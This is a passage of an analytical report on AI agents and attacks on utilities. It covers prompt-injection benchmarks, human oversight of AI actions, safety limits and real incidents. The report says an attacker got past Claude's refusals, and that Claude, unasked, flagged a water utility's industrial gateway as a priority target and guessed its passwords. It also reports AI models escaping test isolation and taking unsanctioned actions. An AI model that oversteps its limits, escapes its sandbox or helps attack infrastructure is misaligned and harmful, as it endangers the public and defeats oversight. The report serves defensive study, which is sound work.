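Newer benchmarks test prompt injection on agents that carry out long tasks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 computing jobs, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, and hid 56 kinds of malicious instruction in the files, program output and other material that the agents read. Across 19 models, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to an AI judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks of the system. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Some of the models are very old, so the average is a poor estimate for current ones.

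Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs, so an operator might get no warning of a failed attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on cases where attacks had often succeeded. Adding protective instructions to the prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did their ordinary work worse. Ready-made safety filters still let about 44% of attacks succeed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition with 464 participants and over 271,000 attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and the attack met criteria for concealing it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and the rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. At the lowest rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 139 tries to have an even chance of succeeding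 at least once. However, participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which an outsider usually can't.

The success of planted instructions also depends on the channel they arrive through. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions planted in a group chat worked against every model tested, while those in emails succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time. A utility could therefore reduce its risk by limiting what an agent with powerful tools can read.

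These general benchmarks don't measure physical harm to a plant. INFUSE's agents type commands into an ordinary computer, and its five categories of harm include stolen data and corrupted software but not damage to equipment. The competition covered coding, computer use and general tool use, and *LivePI* tests channels such as email and chat. NRT-Bench and Xia's grid simulate physical consequences, but neither uses real equipment.

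### How well people catch wrong advice

Human approval works as a safeguard only if people notice when the AI is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a standard definition of automation bias as the tendency to rely on automated cues instead of searching for information oneself. This bias leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a machine's bad advice.

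There is little evidence from control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) tested an AI that recommends actions to operators of a chemical process. With the AI on, operators appeared to have a lower workload and better awareness of the situation, based on questionnaires and eye-tracking, and their heart rates fell. The researchers call these results preliminary and want larger samples.

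The experiment's results with good advice are encouraging, but they don't show how operators would handle bad advice. A calmer operator may understand the plant better or may be checking less. To find out which, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and see which operators catch them.

In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose where to divert a flight, either without AI or with one of three AI designs. In one scenario, Hanover looked attractive but was running out of capacity, and the researchers counted it as overreliance if a pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic. Only two of the pilots who received recommendations thought about traffic, and both ignored the AI's advice. A design that displayed information without making recommendations may also have swayed pilots, because it highlighted slightly wet runways in red.

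*Check the box!*, a paper on personnel selection, summarises earlier flight-simulator studies. Crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so a second approver may not catch what the first missed. Making people responsible for their overall performance reduced the bias. In another study, people whom researchers had warned about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system also did better.

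Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, a review, links overreliance to fatigue, complex situations and having too many tasks at once, as in an emergency. It also warns that people may lose skill and awareness while a machine is in charge and be unprepared when it hands back control. Plant operators may therefore struggle to exercise judgement in an emergency, when it may be most needed.

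It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a waterworks. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of experiments on automation, found only six studies (35% of its total) in which people responded to a machine's proposals. Several involved unmanned vehicles, and in another, people accepted or rejected advice on air traffic. Plant operators have different training and often more time, but they may also see hundreds of correct proposals of the same kind before a bad one.

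### Forty approvals an hour

Even a perfectly attentive operator has time to check only a limited number of actions. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent at a waterworks proposes 40 actions an hour, and a careful check takes four minutes. Checking them all would take 160 minutes of work per hour, which requires about 2.7 operators. One operator doing nothing else could check 15 actions an hour.

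If the operator checks only 15 of the AI's 40 actions, the waterworks could let the other 25 go ahead unchecked. If one of the 40 is unsafe and the operator picks 15 at random, the chance of checking the unsafe one is 37.5%. Holding back the other 25 would be safer but would waste most of the AI's work, and some of those actions might be urgent. The operator could also approve all 40 by spending 90 seconds on each, which would look like full oversight in the records.

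An hourly average also doesn't show busy periods. If a burst main causes ten proposals at once, a single operator needs 40 minutes to check them all. By then, conditions at the plant may have changed so much that the first few approvals no longer make sense.

A better approach is to reserve human checks for actions that could do serious harm. If 28 of the 40 actions are small adjustments within limits an engineer has approved in advance, the other 12 take 48 minutes to check, which one operator can just manage. Software outside the AI should classify the actions, as in NRT-Bench, because a manipulated agent could label a dangerous action as routine. The limits should also apply to the total change over an hour, because many small adjustments can add up to a large one.

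### Protection that can't wait for a person

Some decisions leave no time for human approval. When a short circuit sends a very high current through a power line, the relay has to disconnect the line before the current damages equipment. If the relay has 100 milliseconds, a four-minute check would take 2,400 times as long. More staff or a better display wouldn't solve this problem, because a person could hardly notice the alarm in that time.

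A relay can act without waiting for human approval because an engineer has set its rule in advance. A person still has authority over the rule, but not over each action. A simple program can constrain an AI in the same way, by blocking any command that would push a tank's level or a line's voltage past a fixed limit, however persuasive the AI's reasons are.

As Xia points out, such designs usually assume that the program knows the true state of the equipment. If an attacker has falsified the readings, even a strict limit based on them gives little protection. Independent readings help but can be slow. Xia's direct check takes 0.2 milliseconds to compute, while smart meters take minutes to return a reading on request. The check could therefore protect a decision to lift export caps, but it would be too slow to replace a relay.

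False readings are one more reason to keep a plant's safety instrumented system separate from both the ordinary controls and the AI. Cary and Cebul note that a cyberattack can't reach a mechanical device with no network connection, such as a pressure relief valve. Such a device also works the same way even if the AI has made a mistake or been deceived by an attacker. Two separate software systems protect less than they seem to. Xia cites a classic experiment in which independently written versions of a program failed together more often than expected by chance.

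Fixed limits and safety systems mainly prevent damage, so they may not keep the service running. An AI could cut off a town's water by keeping the pumps off, without exceeding any pressure limit. An attacker could also trick the AI into pushing the plant towards a limit until the safety system shuts everything down. Engineers can add minimum limits, such as a lowest permitted tank level, but a person still has to judge whether a shutdown or a risky repair would be worse for the public. There is usually more time to make those decisions than to respond to a short circuit.

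### What a test should record

Testers can find out whether the operators or the AI control a plant by staging an exercise in which the AI is sometimes wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately impairing an AI system to see whether its users notice. In the paper's military example, the AI makes severe and mild mistakes, and operators are supposed to find them by comparing its conclusions with other data. A utility could run a similar exercise on a simulator without endangering the public.

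Suppose the AI in such a drill proposes 100 actions, ten of them unsafe. The operator approves four of the unsafe ones, and a fixed limit blocks one of those four. In a separate part of the drill, the AI starts acting on a false reading at 10:00. The operator notices at 10:07 and has full manual control at 10:12.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the invented drill |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | Share of unsafe proposals that a person accepts | 4 of 10 |
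| Unsafe actions executed | Share of unsafe proposals that reach the equipment, with or without approval | 3 of 10 |
| Time to notice | From the start of unsafe behaviour until a person recognises it | 7 minutes |
| Time to regain manual control | From recognition until only the person's commands take effect | 5 minutes |

Testers need to count both the unsafe actions that the operator approved and those that reached the equipment. Recording only the three that reached the equipment would miss the one that the operator approved but the fixed limit blocked, while recording only approvals would miss any that the AI carried out without asking. They should also count the safe proposals that the operator rejected, because an operator who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

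Testers need to judge safety by the true state of the simulated plant, since the operator's screen may show false information. Xia used a hidden evaluator to do this. Testers could also vary whether operators see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* did this with 150 laypeople who judged defendants' guilt with faulty AI support.

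The time to notice a problem and the time to regain control both need careful definitions. Pressing a button marked "manual" doesn't restore control if the AI's queued commands still run, so the clock should stop only when those commands no longer have any effect. Testers also have to report how many operators never notice the problem. If three of ten operators notice after two, four and six minutes and the other seven never do, an average of four minutes describes only the three who noticed.

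## What real incidents show

Real attacks are a useful check on the tests because attackers choose their own targets and methods, whereas the designers of a drill decide what will go wrong. Few public cases involve both AI and an attempted attack on operational technology (OT). The best documented is an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026.

### The Monterrey intrusion

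In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from a two-month campaign against Mexican government bodies. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the material came from servers the attacker controlled and included a record of 1,088 prompts that led AI to execute 5,317 commands. Gambit brought in Dragos to examine the attack on the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

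The attacker used two companies' models for different jobs. Anthropic's Claude helped plan the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the attack tools. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers, and the attacker then gave those reports to Claude. Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but Gambit found that the attacker got around Claude's safeguards in just 40 minutes.

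After breaking into the utility's office network, the attacker had Claude explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant's control systems and the offices and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Nobody had asked Claude to look for operational technology (OT), but SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude classed the gateway as valuable because of its importance to national infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target.

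The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of default and utility-specific passwords, and ran two rounds of automated guesses. Every guess failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone got into the control systems. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, lists the utility's exposed data as 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bids. Some of these might describe the plant's equipment, which could help a later attacker.

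The attempt on OT apparently failed because the right password wasn't on Claude's lists. Help Net Security credits the utility's decent password hygiene. Claude never reached the pumps, so the failure is poor evidence of what it could have done with them. Dragos writes that AI helped the attacker develop a "viable access pathway" to OT, which seems overstated, since every attempt on that route failed.

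### Novelty, speed and control

Dragos found nothing new in the attacker's techniques. Claude's main program had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, but the modules used publicly known methods for jobs such as stealing passwords and moving between computers. Dragos was more impressed by the speed. A separate program for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos judges that AI cut the development of such tools from days or weeks to hours. It also reports that Claude identified the gateway within hours of getting access to the office network, which usually takes considerably longer by hand.

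These estimates come from experienced investigators and are probably right about the direction. But nobody timed a similar attacker without AI on the same network, so the case doesn't measure uplift. The "hours" also cover only the time until Claude identified the gateway, and nobody knows how long the rest of the attack would have taken. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from the water sector's information-sharing body, concludes that utilities have much less time between a break-in and a potential effect on operations. The evidence supports Dragos' narrower claim that they have less time before someone *attempts* to enter the plant's systems.

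The records are more informative about who controlled the attacks. Across the campaign, AI executed about five commands per prompt, so a person was giving directions fairly often. Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the attackers compromised several of the victims manually. At the utility, Claude proposed the target, and according to Help Net Security, a person told it to attack.

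Dragos therefore cautions that it doesn't currently see AI attacking infrastructure autonomously. A think-tank analyst went too far in telling Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge", since the attacker at Monterrey showed no such knowledge and didn't get in.

Dragos makes a better argument on the download page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Far more attackers specialise in IT than in OT, and AI may steer some of them towards plants they would otherwise have ignored. Even if most of their attempts failed, as the one in Monterrey did, the few successes could matter. If 5% of such gateways still had a default password and AI-assisted intruders came across 50 of them, the chance of their getting into at least one would be about 92%.

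### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) warns that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which directly control industrial equipment, in US sectors such as energy, water and chemicals. The scripts pose as ordinary monitoring software but can read and change a controller's memory and program. The attackers look for poorly protected PLCs that are reachable from the internet, so they may not have to go through an office network first.

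The agencies believe the attackers are scouting and practising so they can disrupt operations later. They don't name the attackers or any victim, or report any physical damage. They say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts, but they give no figures and don't explain how they know AI wrote these. The scripts exploit known flaws and weak passwords, which fits Dragos' view that AI is adding speed more than new methods.

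Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a campaign that continued into June 2026 and affected municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, along with ministries and a transport organisation. It reports no access to OT. Its evidence for AI use includes a numbered series of scripts that the attackers kept correcting, but this is weak evidence because people work that way without AI too. A chat interface for language models on one of the attackers' own servers is stronger evidence. AI hadn't made these attackers especially competent, since they struggled to copy the data they wanted and left the chat interface open to the internet.

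### Recent attacks with physical effects

Other attackers have damaged or stopped equipment, and nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. Help Net Security describes one attack on an Israeli food producer, in which an intruder took over the controls of a refrigeration system and forced valves to stay open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the controller's password. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors didn't match the originals. The security company Profero, which handled the response, attributes the campaign to a group that it says the Iranian state directs.

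Much less information is public about two other cases. In an October article, Help Net Security mentions that over the previous six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. It doesn't name the utilities or the plant. There isn't enough detail to tell whether the attackers damaged the turbine or its operators shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline's operators did with their pipeline.

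According to Help Net Security, the FBI found that the group that has been attacking American PLCs with vendors' own software had copied project files from the controllers and altered the data on operators' screens. Attackers had therefore falsified screens at real sites, with no publicly known help from AI, before Booz Allen's trial raised the possibility.

Cyberattacks with physical effects are still rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security vendor Waterfall's count of 57 worldwide in 2025. If attacks happened independently at a steady rate, chance alone would typically change that count by about ten from one year to the next. AI could therefore raise the number of attacks by 20%, or about 11 a year, and no one could tell from the total.

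### Whether attackers lack knowledge of the process

These attacks are rare even though many controllers are poorly protected. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026 and found many attempts to interfere with industrial controls "timid, lazy, or clumsy". As Help Net Security presents the argument, few attackers know enough about the physical process, such as which valve positions will destroy a compressor.

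Two pieces of malware show how widely attackers' skill varies. One, fast16, has core components that date from 2005. It corrupts the results of engineering simulations, and some of its triggers respond only to calculations relevant to nuclear weapons. Its creators must have understood weapon design very well. The other, ZionSiphon, targets Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, but an error in the code that checks for the right kind of target makes it delete itself.

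ZionSiphon is weaker support for the argument than it first appears. According to the security company Darktrace, a working version could have raised chlorine levels and water pressure, so its creator knew roughly what would harm the public. The creator failed at programming. Besides the faulty check, the function that was supposed to do the damage only added text to a file, and support for industrial protocols was incomplete. Better code would have made up much of the difference between ZionSiphon and the attack on the food producer, although Help Net Security writes that domain knowledge is "the whole distance" between them. AI is already good at finding and fixing such errors, so it could make an attacker like this more dangerous without teaching them anything about water treatment.

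Inferring an attacker's knowledge from the damage is also risky. The intruder at the food producer may well have understood refrigeration, but someone who forced valves open at many plants without understanding any of them would eventually cause damage too. In a separate case, the same attacker erased a controller's settings, which takes much less knowledge.

Kaspersky's argument still seems right for attacks that aim at a particular, lasting effect. Whether AI is starting to supply the missing knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. At Monterrey, Claude recognised a piece of industrial software and explained why it mattered, and Help Net Security treats this as "exactly the ingredient" that has been scarce. But nothing in the public accounts of Monterrey shows that Claude knew what would damage the plant, which is different from knowing that a gateway leads to it. The scripts in the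 US agencies' warning show that AI can help with a controller's protocol, which was never the scarce part.

A language model could learn general knowledge of the process from textbooks, such as what liquid refrigerant does to a compressor. An analyst quoted by TechTarget worries that AI can also absorb technical drawings and process manuals from public sources. Kaspersky expects models to learn from the problems that industrial firms type into them, which would require AI companies to train on those conversations.

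The rest is specific to the site, such as which valve a given address controls, but attackers can steal it. Dragos reports that several groups now take configuration files and alarm data from plants and study how the plants' control loops work. AI could help them read what they have stolen. Most of the models in CritBench could already read a substation's configuration files well, but the benchmark didn't test whether they could work out which change would do the most harm.

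Researchers could safely test whether AI lowers the barrier Kaspersky described by using a simulated plant with invented equipment. They would give the plant's files to engineers from other industries, let half of them use AI, and ask everyone to identify the plant states that would cause lasting damage. They would then check the answers in the simulator. If the group with AI did much better, that would suggest AI is lowering the barrier.

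### When tests reached real systems

Some of the best-documented cases of AI attacking real organisations are accidents during testing. Testers run the models themselves, so they know AI was involved and normally have a full record of what it did. None of the cases described here involved a plant, but they matter to any utility that wants to try an AI agent.

The isolation failed in different ways. Anthropic's models got out through a partner's misconfigured test, while OpenAI's models bypassed the controls before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In AISI's test the same month, the rules for using the internet were unclear, and the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of these actions, but they wouldn't have fixed the misconfiguration, and a model that tries to get out may ignore them.

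A utility should therefore make it physically impossible for an agent under test to reach the working plant. The testbed should have no cable or radio link to the plant, including the remote connections that vendors use for maintenance, which are easy to forget. Before each session, a person can try to connect to outside systems from the agent's computer and confirm that the attempt fails. The testbed should also have its own passwords, because an agent that does get out could use shared ones to log in to the plant's systems.

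AISI's figures also show that a short trial can easily miss the problem. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of runs. A utility that tested an agent with the same rate in only ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 runs in a row without an incident. Even then, an agent that recognised the testbed as a simulation might behave differently in the plant.

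An agent that passes could start by only making suggestions, which engineers compare with what they would have done. If the utility later lets it change anything, the fixed limits outside the agent have to be working from the first day.

### How the tests compare with real attacks

The Monterrey incident suggests that tests of AI working alone can badly underestimate what a person and AI can do together. No model had finished The Last Ones until Mythos Preview did so in results published in April 2026. By then, the Monterrey attacker had already broken into several real government networks using less capable commercial models that were available around January. Real attackers can supply ideas the model lacks, break into some systems by hand and abandon a difficult target for an easier one, while a benchmark requires the model to succeed on the target it is given.

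| Stage of an attack | What tests showed | What happened in real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Take over an office network | The best models can do it alone in simulations | A person with older models did it at several organisations |
| Find a route to the plant | Booz Allen's models found a gateway to 14 devices | Claude found a gateway at Monterrey without being asked |
| Get into the control systems | Default passwords often worked on Booz Allen's testbed | Password guesses failed at Monterrey; other attackers found PLCs open to the internet |
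| Send a command | GPT-5.1 scored 98.1% with access and purpose-built tools | Attackers did it with vendors' own software |
| Choose a change that does lasting damage | Hardly tested | An intruder destroyed compressors, with no publicly known use of AI |
| Keep the service down | Hardly tested | The food producer needed most of a week to rebuild |

The laboratory results match real incidents most closely on models' ability to find a route to the plant. In both the Monterrey intrusion and Booz Allen's trial, a model with little guidance recognised an industrial gateway as a way to reach other equipment. The trial came nine months after the intrusion, so it confirmed an ability that a real incident had already shown.

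Tests can overstate the danger when, like Frenos's, they give the model what a real attacker would have to find. A simulator that assumed a default password on the gateway would have counted Claude's plan for Monterrey as workable.

But ranges that start in an office network can also make a plant look better protected than it is. The attackers in the US agencies' warning went straight to controllers connected to the internet. A model that gets stuck in the IT section of Cooling Tower would have no such section to get through at those sites. Testers could include a few badly configured sites like these alongside the hardened ones, since attackers who can choose their targets will probably prefer the easier ones.

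### Why incident evidence is incomplete

Victims have good reasons to keep quiet about an attack, and some dispute that it happened. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute dismissed the breach Gambit described. The investigators' published victim counts also differ. Gambit lists nine government organisations, while Dragos lists 11 plus the water utility. The attacker's identity is unknown, although the consistent use of Spanish is a clue.

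The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Check Point Research notes that every AI-assisted operation in its review came to light because the attackers made mistakes or an AI company noticed the activity, not through the victims' own defences. Suppose 100 attackers use AI, 20 of them careless and 80 careful, and investigators discover half of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. The investigators would know of ten careless attackers and four careful ones, and might conclude that most attackers who use AI are amateurs. The Monterrey attacker, whose servers revealed the prompts, may be less skilled than the typical attacker who uses AI.

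The same problem affects the attacks that caused physical damage. The attackers may have used AI even though the attacks haven't been publicly attributed to it. A controller receives the same command whether a person or a model wrote it, so a plant's records may contain no trace of AI. If the intruder at the food producer had asked a chatbot about compressors beforehand, the engineers who rebuilt the system would have had no way to find out.

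Most of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell security. Dragos, which sells OT network monitoring, concludes from Monterrey that prevention alone is increasingly insufficient and that utilities need to monitor their OT networks. The advice may be sound, but at Monterrey a preventive measure, a good password, kept the attacker out. Dragos also has ties to the AI industry. Its *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026) mentions non-public work with AI developers and tests of its own product under Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme. Dragos' more restrained findings about Monterrey, that the techniques were familiar and the attack wasn't autonomous, are easier to trust because they are less useful for selling security products.

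AI companies can see what someone asked a model to do, which a plant can't. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, OpenAI confirms that someone used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised Mexican systems, and says it has banned the accounts. But outsiders can rarely check such statements. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group linked to China had used Claude for espionage, independent researchers disputed the claim because it included no technical evidence they could examine.

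To establish that AI contributed to physical damage, investigators would ideally match an AI company's logs with the plant's records of what happened to the equipment and when. At Monterrey, investigators had the prompts because the attacker lost control of them. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no AI company has any logs.
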